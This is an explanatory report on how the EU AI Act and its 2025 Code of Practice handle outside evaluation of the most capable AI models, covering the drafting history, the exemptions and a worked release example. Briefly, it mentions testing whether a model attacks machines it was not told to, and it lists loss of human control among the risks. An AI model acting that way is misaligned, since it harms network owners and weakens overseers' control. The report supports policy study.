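# Mandatory third-party evaluation of AI models under the EU AI Act

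## What the AI Act asks of the largest models and who may test them

Third-party evaluation of an AI model is testing by someone other than the company that developed it. The European Union's main law on this is the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and whose provisions have begun to apply in stages since then. The Act requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and it allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to run its own evaluations. It does not clearly require a company to have an outsider test its model, and how close it comes to doing so depends on a few definitions.

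### Systems, models and providers

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A model, such as a language model, is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A system, such as a chatbot, is a product built by adding a user interface or other parts to a model. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. As a rough test, the European Commission says in its published Q&A on the Act that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

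The maker of a high-risk system, such as software for border control, must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it, in which the maker or an outside body checks it against the Act's requirements. The chapter on general-purpose models contains no equivalent, and a company can release a model without anyone's approval.

That chapter applies only to the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, points out that this holds wherever the company has its headquarters. The Commission also treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if, for instance, the model is essential to a service that the company sells in the EU. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes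 a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Most of the relevant duties apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can fall into this category.

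A model joins the group automatically if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model. Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, but it is practical because a company has to reserve computing power in advance and so knows before training ends whether it will cross the threshold. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

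The provider may contest the presumption with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. On the Commission's reading, good safeguards do not count as such evidence, because they reduce a risk that the model still presents. The extra duties apply in full unless and until the Commission accepts the provider's case.

The other route is designation by the Commission, which can decide that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel (described below). The criteria include the number of parameters, the number of registered users, and how autonomously the model can act and use tools. The Commission can also amend the threshold as training methods and hardware change.

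Companies often keep training a model after release and market the result under a new name. For now, the Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large initial training run as the same model. Several products with different names, and perhaps noticeably different abilities, can therefore legally be one model, and outsiders may lack the technical details needed to tell whether they are.

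### The duties of Article 55

*Article 55* gives providers of these models duties beyond those that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The first, according to the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy, is to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the "state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and providers must document that testing. The purpose is to find and reduce systemic risks.

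Besides testing the model, a provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the regulator without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack, since anyone who stole a copy of the model could run it without the safeguards.

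The article requires the provider to perform the evaluation and mentions no other tester, so a company that used only its own staff would seem to comply if its methods were good enough. The article largely leaves it to other documents to define "good enough". Until a harmonised European standard exists, a provider may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Following such a standard, unlike following the code, would create a presumption of compliance, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. A provider that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which does deal with outside evaluators, therefore matters more than its voluntary status suggests.

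The European Commission's text of *Article 53* also requires providers of general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk, to document their testing process and evaluation results and give this documentation to the regulator on request. The regulator can therefore learn a good deal about a company's tests without running any itself. Some open-source models are exempt, but never those with systemic risk.

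### Evaluation and audit

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards. In a hypothetical cybersecurity evaluation, testers build a copy of a small company's network on isolated machines and hide a file on one of the servers. They give the model a command line and tell it to retrieve the file, which it can do only by breaking in. They run the test fifty times, and the model retrieves the file in twelve of them, a success rate of 24%.

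That figure describes a capability. The same set-up can reveal a tendency if the testers check whether the model also attacks machines it was not told to attack. To test the safeguards, they would use the version meant for the public, which should refuse the task, and try to persuade it to comply, perhaps by claiming to own the network.

The result of such a test depends heavily on who runs it and how hard they try. A high score is fairly good evidence that the model can break into networks of this kind. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may be harmless, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or unclear instructions. A company that wants to release its model has some reason to be content with a low score, which is the basic argument for using outside testers. However, an outsider with three days and a restricted connection may well produce a lower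 score than the company's own engineers would.

An audit checks whether the company follows its stated rules and whether its evidence is reliable. An auditor looking at the same cyber test would check whether the company ran it when its safety policy required, whether the version it tested was the version it sold, and whether the logs contain twelve successes in fifty runs. If the policy requires extra safeguards at a score of 20% or more, the auditor would also check that they are in place. The auditor could do all of this without querying the model. A law that made outside audits compulsory could therefore still let the company run every test itself. Compulsory outside evaluation could produce excellent measurements of the model but little knowledge of how the company behaves.

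### The supervisors and the dates

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, whose authority to enforce the rules on these models the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as exclusive. The Office is not a separate legal entity, so the Act's references to it mean the Commission. National authorities enforce many of the rules on AI systems. They can ask the Commission to use its powers against a model's provider but cannot use those powers themselves.

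The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises the Commission and national governments on applying the Act consistently, but it does not test models.

The scientific panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, including on how to evaluate models and which ones to class as posing systemic risk. The Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. A simple majority of members must support an alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Panel members may also evaluate models for the Commission, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (Future of Life Institute,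 2026). The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, and how far people can monitor what models are doing.

Providers have had to comply with the rules on general-purpose models, including Article 55, since 2 August 2025. For the first twelve months, the AI Office could engage with them only informally, as Lawfare explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission described this as a period for technical exchanges and said it would treat signatories of the Code that had not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

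Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 111*. Because the Commission takes a broad view of what counts as a single model, the later deadline may also apply to a new version released in late 2026, whatever its name, if it derives from a training run behind a model already on the market before August 2025.

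### Three meanings of "mandatory"

"Mandatory third-party evaluation" can mean that the law requires the provider to hire an outside evaluator, requires the provider to give the regulator access on request, or requires the regulator to test every model of a certain class.

Suppose a company called Marram finishes a model called Tern in the autumn of 2026. Training took 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold for presuming systemic risk, and Marram does not contest the presumption. Its own engineers run the mock-network test and record twelve successes in fifty attempts. Marram judges this acceptable and prepares to release Tern in the EU.

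Under a duty to hire, Marram would have to engage an outside laboratory and give it access to Tern. Skipping this step would break the law even if Marram's internal testing were flawless. Perhaps the laboratory, with better tools, gets the file in twenty-five of fifty runs, and Marram has to reconsider its safeguards. But unless the law set further terms, Marram would choose and pay the laboratory and decide how much of the model it could see. The Act does not plainly contain this duty. Recital 114, in its preamble, mentions external testing only as one possibility, and the Code of Practice goes further but leaves exceptions.

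A duty to admit works differently, because it applies only when the regulator asks for access. Marram could release Tern based on its own test results. If the AI Office then asked for access to run its own test, Marram would have to provide it or risk a fine. If the Office never asked, no outsider would have to test Tern, and Marram would still have complied. Outside evaluation is already compulsory in the EU in this sense, since Article 92 gives the Commission such a power. How much this power protects anyone depends on how often the Commission uses it and on whether the prospect of an evaluation makes companies test more carefully beforehand.

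Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" evaluate models, but it has no duty to do so and decides case by case. If testing were mandatory, the AI Office would have to evaluate Marram's model Tern because it belongs to the systemic-risk group, and it would have to evaluate competitors' models in that group too. Marram could not choose a lenient tester, and the Office could not skip a model because staff were busy or the company had a good reputation. If Tern went untested, the Office would be at fault. Such a rule would require enough public evaluators to keep up with the industry's releases, and a decision on which new versions of Tern need a fresh test.

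## How outside testing became optional in the text of the Act

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their intended use, and a language model has no single intended use. The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the European Union, responded to this gap in their position of 6 December 2022, which added rules for general-purpose *systems* and left the Commission to adapt the high-risk requirements to those systems later. Neither text required anyone, inside or outside the company developing a model, to test the model itself.

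### Parliament's "independent experts"

The European Parliament, which must approve such a law along with the Council, adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its new Article 28b covered foundation models, roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. It would have required providers to "demonstrate through appropriate design, testing and analysis" that they had dealt with foreseeable risks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

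Article 28b mentioned independent experts twice, once for reducing risks during development and once for evaluating the model. Both mentions followed the words "such as", so using experts was an example of a suitable method rather than a requirement. Lawyers at two firms read it that way. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) says providers "may seek to rely on" independent experts, and Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* says experts "can be consulted".

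Microsoft read the same words as an obligation. In its recommendations to the negotiators, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (11 September 2023), the company objected to "mandatory involvement of independent experts" and asked them to delete both references. It argued that a blanket requirement for all foundation models would be disproportionate. It also considered the requirement unworkable, because the market for such audits was new and short of expertise and nobody knew who would qualify as an independent expert. Microsoft added that it had already committed to arranging for independent auditors to access its new and highly capable models.

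The law firms' reading fits the wording better. Microsoft still had some reason to worry, because a provider that used no experts would have had to show that its other methods were appropriate, and a regulator might well have treated the example in the law as the norm. Microsoft objected mostly to the rule's breadth, since it would have covered small and harmless models as well as the most capable ones.

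Some groups wanted the law to go further than Parliament had. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued in October 2023 that developers should give vetted researchers access to carry out external inspections such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Its *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the precedent. The proposal would have given researchers a right of access, which providers could have satisfied without hiring anyone.

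### The plan for vetted red-testers

Parliament and the Council settle their differences in trilogues, closed meetings that the Commission also attends. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, sent the other governments a note a week before the trilogue of 24 October. The note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), included a duty to hire outside testers.

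The note proposed two tiers. Providers of any foundation model would document the results of their internal red-teaming. Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also have to arrange "regular external red-teaming through vetted red-testers" before release and again if they retrained the model. They would have to send the results to the planned AI Office, which would check the testers' expertise and keep a register of testers for providers to choose from. Spain borrowed the idea from the "trusted flaggers" of the Digital Services Act, organisations with recognised expertise in reporting illegal content to platforms.

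The same duty would have applied to general-purpose systems in wide use, with suggested thresholds of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. The Office would also have organised regular compliance checks by independent auditors or researchers after a very capable model was released. These checks would have covered the provider's transparency duties, so they would have been closer to audits than to tests of the model.

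This plan addressed two of Microsoft's complaints. It limited the duty to the most capable and most widely used products, and the register would have made clear who qualified. Its only measure against the shortage of testers was to have the Office support independent red-teaming and develop best practices for it.

The plan also had very little detail. The note presented its ideas as "landing zones", meaning possible areas of compromise, "without concrete drafting proposals". In a statement on its website, Hub France IA (2024), a French association of AI companies, rejected the definition of very capable models as impractical and called the external red-teaming process "not sufficiently clear". The association accepted that very capable models can pose increased risks but asked for a clearer definition.

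### How the duty disappeared

The October trilogue ended without agreement on foundation models, although a deal on a tiered approach had seemed close, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Spain then circulated new drafts in early November. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* describes one of them as requiring adversarial evaluation of "high-impact" models by "internal or qualified external red teams". It places this obligation on the Commission, which makes it hard to tell whose staff "internal" referred to. Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* also puts the Commission in charge of audits, which it could choose to delegate to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers.

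By mid-November the dispute was about whether the Act should regulate models at all. In an informal position paper, Germany, France and Italy (2023) insisted that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such", an approach they called necessary to preserve both innovation and safety. They wanted codes of conduct without a sanctions regime, which they called "mandatory self-regulation" (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023).

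Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to later implementing rules might break the deadlock. He said this was not the outcome he wanted, according to Mangin in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Researchers and civil society groups backed the Spanish approach in a joint letter, described in Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. The signatories wanted binding obligations for models, the more urgent cause at that point, and their support for the general approach is weak evidence of their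 views on outside testers.

On 28 November Spain circulated a compromise, this time with full legal wording. This second note from the Council of the European Union dropped the vetted red-testers. All providers of general-purpose models had to "perform model evaluation", and those whose models posed systemic risk also had to assess and mitigate that risk. The provider's own use of outside testers was mentioned only in an annex on technical documentation, which called for a description, "where applicable", of "(internal and/or external) adversarial testing".

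The part on enforcement still provided for independent experts. The Commission could appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf if the provider's documents were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. In six weeks, the duty on providers had changed from hiring outside experts to giving them access when the Commission asked. The regular compliance checks in the October plan had also become optional for the Commission.

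The deal that negotiators reached in December set minimum standards for all foundation models, as the law professor Hacker (2023) noted in a statement of 9 December. The Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 is tougher in some respects than the November compromise. The compute threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which brings in more models. The duty to evaluate now covers only models with systemic risk, but it expressly includes adversarial testing. Article 55 still does not mention outside testers. They appear in the preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 114*, under which providers are to carry out adversarial testing "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

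### Rejected or left out?

The drafters knew about external testing and deliberately left it optional. The governments had a proposal for compulsory external red-teaming before them in October, and the November compromise and the final recital both mention external testing as something a provider might do.

However, the October plan was never formally rejected, because it never became a draft article that anyone could vote down. The November note does not explain why the red-testers were dropped. It describes the new provisions as containing "only very limited obligations" and as reflecting the governments' latest feedback, which suggests a general wish for lighter rules but no particular objection to outside testing. The reason may have come up in the trilogues, which take place in private.

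The only reasons on record come from Microsoft, which found Parliament's wording disproportionate and impractical, and Hub France IA, which found the October plan unclear. Anything beyond that is inference. The most likely explanation is that the duty was dropped because of the larger fight with Germany, France and Italy, since a government that opposed binding rules for models was unlikely to accept compulsory outside testing of them. The timing mostly fits, though the looser wording that Akin Gump describes seems to predate the three governments' paper. Officials may also have shared Microsoft's doubts about the supply of testers, but neither Spanish note mentions such doubts.

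### Why some high-risk systems need an outside body

The same negotiators had little trouble agreeing on outside assessment elsewhere in the Act. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) lists obligations for high-risk systems and rules on conformity assessment bodies among the less controversial topics on which they had reached political agreement by July 2023. A Council of the European Union progress note of 24 November lists nearly all of Articles 30 to 55a, a range that includes the article on conformity assessment, as provisionally agreed at the July and early October trilogues. In its October note, Spain also suggested extending third-party assessment to systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

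Article 43 requires outside assessment for only some high-risk AI systems. The maker of a biometric system, such as software that identifies people by their faces, may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has checked for competence and independence. For most other high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, the maker does the assessment itself. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products, which often require a notified body.

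A notified body's work is mostly an audit, as defined in the previous section. It examines the maker's quality management and technical documentation, and runs its own tests if it finds the maker's tests unsatisfactory.

This scheme depends on having criteria to assess against. For high-risk systems, the Act lists requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight, and standards bodies turn these into technical detail. Those standards were not ready, and Microsoft expected them in early 2025. General-purpose models were much further from having such criteria. Spain conceded in its October note that there were no tools yet to "predict and measure the capabilities" of the most advanced models, and that knowledge of their systemic risks was still evolving. An outside tester could have reported what a model did, but would have had no agreed standard for deciding whether it passed.

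The lack of standards did not by itself mean that outside testing had to wait. Under Article 43, the maker of a biometric system loses the right to assess its own system when no suitable standard exists, presumably because the assessment would then depend more on the maker's own judgement. The same reasoning would favour outside testers for models. Under the October plan, testers also would not have needed a pass mark, because their task was to look for vulnerabilities and send the results to the Office, not to certify a model as safe.

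The scheme also depends on having enough accredited bodies. Notified bodies for medical devices and machinery existed long before the AI Act and could add AI to their work, whereas no official body had accredited anyone to test frontier models. This was an obstacle in 2023, but Spain's register was meant to remove it, and a duty limited to a handful of models could have started with few testers.

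Finally, each update to a general-purpose model could make an earlier assessment obsolete. Article 43 handles this by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, and the October plan would have repeated the red-teaming after retraining. Updates therefore complicate testing but don't rule it out, although repeated tests cost time and money and someone has to decide which changes require them.

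AI models had no testing standards or accredited testers, and they were only partly a stable product. These gaps were good reasons to phase in an outside-testing duty or keep it narrow, but weaker reasons to have no duty at all. There is little evidence that they are why outside testing became optional.

### Does Article 55 require outsiders anyway?

One could argue that the adopted text requires outside testing because a provider's evaluation must reflect the "state of the art". If the best current practice includes independent testing, a purely internal evaluation would not meet that standard. Article 55 also says the testing is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and a provider whose staff are likely to miss such risks does not serve that purpose. Point (b) of the article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with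 Systemic Risk*, separately requires providers to "assess and mitigate" those risks. That duty is broad enough to cover outside help, and the AI Office has since stated that point (b) covers external evaluators.

The case against reading the Act as requiring outside testing is stronger. "State of the art" describes the protocols and tools, which concern how a test is done, not who does it. The legislators named an outside body where they wanted one, as in Article 43, or in Article 92 for the Commission's own evaluations. The Act's binding annex on technical documentation kept the phrase "internal and/or external" from the November compromise, and it would be odd to let providers document purely internal testing if that were unlawful. EU courts also expect rules that carry penalties to be clear, and a company could fairly say it had no warning that outside testing was required.

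Recital 114 also suggests that outside testing is optional, though the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has long held that recitals are not binding and cannot override an article. The recital therefore cannot create a duty to hire outside testers, or cancel one if Article 55 contained it. It can help interpret an article that leaves the point open, and its phrase "internal or independent external testing" most naturally means that either kind is enough. *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, a news report by The Decoder on the first draft of the Code of Practice, also concludes that the Act does not provide for external audits and that the recital merely mentions external testing. Companies later used this point to argue against the Code.

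The drafting history supports this reading but adds little to it. A court might note that compulsory red-teaming was proposed and then dropped, but it would probably give the proposal limited weight because it appeared without legal wording in an internal Council paper marked for restricted distribution.

The words "as appropriate" could mean that the provider chooses whichever kind of testing it prefers, or that the circumstances determine which kind is appropriate, in which case the Commission can disagree with the provider's choice. Suppose that Marram, the company from the earlier example, employs nobody who can judge whether Tern's answers would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. An internal test of that risk would be close to worthless, and Marram would have to hire a biologist or bring in an outside laboratory to meet the standard of Article 55. If it did neither, it would be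 in breach because its evaluation was inadequate, not because it lacked an outside tester. A competitor with a good biology team could test its model entirely in-house and comply.

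## Outside evaluation in the Code of Practice, from first draft to final text

A company with competent staff can comply with the AI Act without using outside evaluators. If it signs the Code of Practice, however, it must bring them in under the Safety and Security chapter, unless its model is no riskier than an earlier one or it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and around 1,000 participants from industry, governments, universities and civil society commented on their work. The experts published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. The provision on outside evaluation changed in each version.

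### The three drafts

Under the first draft (14 November 2024), signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by The Decoder. The draft gave the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples of testers. They were meant to measure risks more accurately and to reassure people outside the company. They could also review evidence that the company had gathered itself, which is closer to an audit.

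This sentence contained no exemption, but it didn't define "sufficient", so a company would have had to guess how much testing was enough until the AI Office published guidance. A company might also have met the commitment by letting the Office test the model, which would have involved the regulator in pre-release work that the Act does not require of it. The Decoder questioned whether the Office had the expertise. It also pointed out that outside testers would learn a great deal about the technology and have to keep it confidential.

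The experts received 354 written submissions on the first draft and published the second on 19 December, five weeks after the first, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). In their introduction to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they said they had focused on clarifying the text, adding detail and making the demands more proportionate.

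The second draft added detail about outside evaluators' working conditions. Providers would give them, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to the model. This description comes from *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a critical industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register. The submission objected that companies normally admitted only selected assessors, under strict guidelines and with security and confidentiality restrictions.

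The submission proposed that the Code also recognise methods that need no such access, such as outside research, responsible disclosure (reporting a flaw to the company before publishing it) and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). It recommended using these after a model's release. They can find problems, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, made outside assessment a separate commitment. Signatories would commit to "obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before releasing a model, unless it "can be deemed sufficiently safe". After release, they would help outsiders carry out further, "exploratory" assessments.

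The March draft of the commitment no longer listed the AI Office as a possible tester. The outside evaluator's task was also broader, because a systemic risk assessment covers the likelihood and severity of harm as well as the model's capabilities. In November "sufficient" had described the amount of testing, while in March "sufficiently" described a model safe enough to go without any.

The final text, published on 10 July 2025, puts the rule on external evaluation in Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, among the technical requirements for model evaluations, rather than in a separate commitment. It requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the signatories' own.

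This is narrower than the March commitment, because the outside evaluator tests the model but leaves the risk assessment to the signatory. In the cyber example from the first section, an outside laboratory would report that the model retrieved the file in twenty-five of fifty runs, and the company would decide whether that was acceptable. The rule also replaces the vague test of a "sufficiently safe" model with a comparison to a specific earlier model, and it adds an exemption for signatories that search for an evaluator and fail to find one.

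The final text is also more precise than the first draft. It sets criteria for who qualifies as an outside evaluator, lists what evaluators should receive, and requires a signatory that doesn't use one to explain why.

### When a signatory needs an outside evaluator

The duty to use outside evaluators is part of the Code's full systemic risk assessment, which a signatory completes before placing a model on the market. The lighter, often automated tests that signatories also run during development do not require them.

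A signatory repeats the full assessment when it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools, a serious incident has occurred or researchers have developed much better tests. It also sends the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed. In either case, the signatory may have to consider outside evaluation again, although it need not redo any part of its earlier assessment that is still adequate.

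Appendix 3.5 applies to each systemic risk separately. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Few organisations are likely to be expert in all four. A signatory may therefore need several evaluators for one model, and can get a good outside test of the model's cyber capabilities while relying on an exemption for biology.

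To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and appropriate information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "independent external" in its glossary as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and being free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions.

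A fee alone presumably does not create financial dependence, or no paid evaluator could qualify. A laboratory that earned most of its income from one AI company would be a harder case. A strict reading protects the quality of the evidence, but it leaves fewer eligible evaluators and makes a failed search more likely.

Evaluators should receive much the same resources as the signatory's own testing teams. Where appropriate, these include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. The signatory also provides computing power and engineering support, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. It can run background checks on people who might gain access to the model's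 parameters.

These terms keep much of what the industry submission had opposed in the second draft, though "non-restrictive" access became "adequate" access. They also make it less likely that an outside evaluator reports a low score only because it lacked time or access.

The final text keeps the March draft's "exploratory" assessments in a separate measure on monitoring after release. Signatories give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of the model, including versions with minimal safeguards (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and do not take legal action against those who test and publish in good faith. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt here too.

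### The exemption for similar models

A signatory needs no outside evaluator for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must be no other reason to believe that the new model is materially riskier. The signatory must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

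The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. Without it, signatories would use up scarce evaluators on models unlikely to present new dangers. It should rarely cover a company's new flagship, which normally scores higher than the previous one.

The exemption's weak point is that no outsider need have tested the reference model. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code's publication, provided that the signatory knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It can also be a newer model that has completed the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. A model that went without outside testing because no evaluator was available can therefore become the reference that exempts its successors.

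The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". "Proven" is too strong, since the signatory makes the comparison itself and can use lightweight benchmarks.

For these comparisons, the Code treats each version of a model separately, so a company that keeps training a model after release can compare the latest version with an earlier one. If it makes each version the reference for the next, small increases could add up to a large one that no single comparison would reveal. A company that honestly applies the requirement to consider other reasons for concern should catch this. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

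### The exemption for a failed search

The second exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite "early search efforts (such as through a public call open for 20 business days)". It must also have promptly notified any evaluators it identified.

The words "such as" make the most concrete part of the rule only an example, as they did in Parliament's clause on independent experts two years earlier. A company could therefore search in some other way, and the Code does not say how long before release a search must start to count as early. However, one of its recitals calls for the Code to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could use that recital against a company that advertised for evaluators on terms no serious laboratory would accept.

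A signatory that relies on this exemption must count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight to give this uncertainty, which could in principle be large enough to rule out a release. The signatory does not have to delay the release until an evaluator is available, or keep searching for one after the release.

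A signatory that uses any exemption must justify it in the Model Report, where it explains to the AI Office why it considers the model safe enough to release. A signatory that relies on a similar model explains how both models meet the criteria. A signatory that did use outside evaluators explains why it chose them and includes any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows.

The Office should have access to the Model Report by the day of release. But if the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report covers the reasons for releasing the model, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. It need not explain why a signatory used no outside evaluators, so the Office may not see that explanation until three weeks after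 release.

### A release with dates

Suppose Marram, the company from the earlier examples, has signed the Code and plans to release Tern on Monday 14 December 2026. Marram has hired two biologists and can now test for biological risks itself, but it still needs outside evaluators. The exemption for similar models doesn't apply, because Tern is more capable than anything Marram has released before.

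On Monday 5 October, Marram publishes a call for evaluators for all four risks. The call stays open for 20 business days, until Friday 30 October. Marram spends the following week choosing among the applicants and agreeing contracts. The evaluators work from 9 November to 4 December, another 20 business days, which leaves Marram a week to study their results.

Marram finds evaluators for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. For biology, two laboratories reply. One lacks the security to handle an unreleased model, so it does not qualify. The other is well qualified but is testing models for two of Marram's competitors and has no free staff until February 2027.

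Marram has searched publicly for the suggested length of time and contacted every laboratory it could identify, so it can use the exemption for biology. Its own biologists have found that Tern gives little useful help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. Since nobody outside the company has checked this, Marram adds stricter filters on biology questions. It then decides the remaining risk is acceptable and releases Tern on 14 December as planned. If the AI Office accepts the short interim report, the full explanation can follow in January.

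If the second laboratory had been free in November, releasing Tern without that laboratory's evaluation would have violated the Code, even though Tern would have been equally dangerous and Marram would have behaved the same way.

Every company that releases a model that winter can carry out a proper search, find the same few laboratories fully booked, and release its model without an outside test of biological risk. Outside testing would then be least common when many new models appear at once. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that its rules would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Unless the number of evaluators grows at a similar rate, or the Commission narrows the group of models covered, the exemption could become the norm.

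In March 2027, Marram finishes Tern Mini, a smaller model that scores below Tern on every relevant benchmark. Tern can serve as the reference model because it has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. Tern Mini therefore needs no outside test for biology, even though no outsider has ever tested Tern for biology and the laboratory that was busy in November may well be free by then.

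A less careful company might have opened its call on 16 November. That call would also have been open for 20 business days, but it would have closed on Friday 11 December, the last working day before the release, leaving any laboratory that replied no time to test the model. The AI Office could reasonably say that such a search was not early, but probably only after the model was on the market.

### The objections

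Industry groups opposed the rule throughout the drafting. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that tech industry bodies called the outside risk assessments in the third draft "burdensome". Their main legal objection was that the Code went beyond the Act.

The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an article on the blog of the technology trade association CCIA, claimed that legislators had "explicitly rejected" mandatory external assessments when negotiating the Act. This overstates what the documents show, because Spain dropped its plan for compulsory outside testers without a recorded vote or a stated reason. The documents better support CCIA's claim that the legislators considered such a duty and did not adopt it.

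The article also argued that strict rules would defeat the purpose of a voluntary code, because companies that signed would be worse off than those that did not. This is a serious practical objection, since an outside-testing rule has little effect if the companies it is meant for refuse to sign the code. The drafters had to write a rule that most of the leading developers would accept.

A second submission in the German lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued against compulsory outside assessment on practical grounds. It said that few experts could assess systemic risks at the level of the model, that nobody had established criteria for judging whether an outside test was valid, and that requiring such tests would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit. It also relied on the wording of recital 114.

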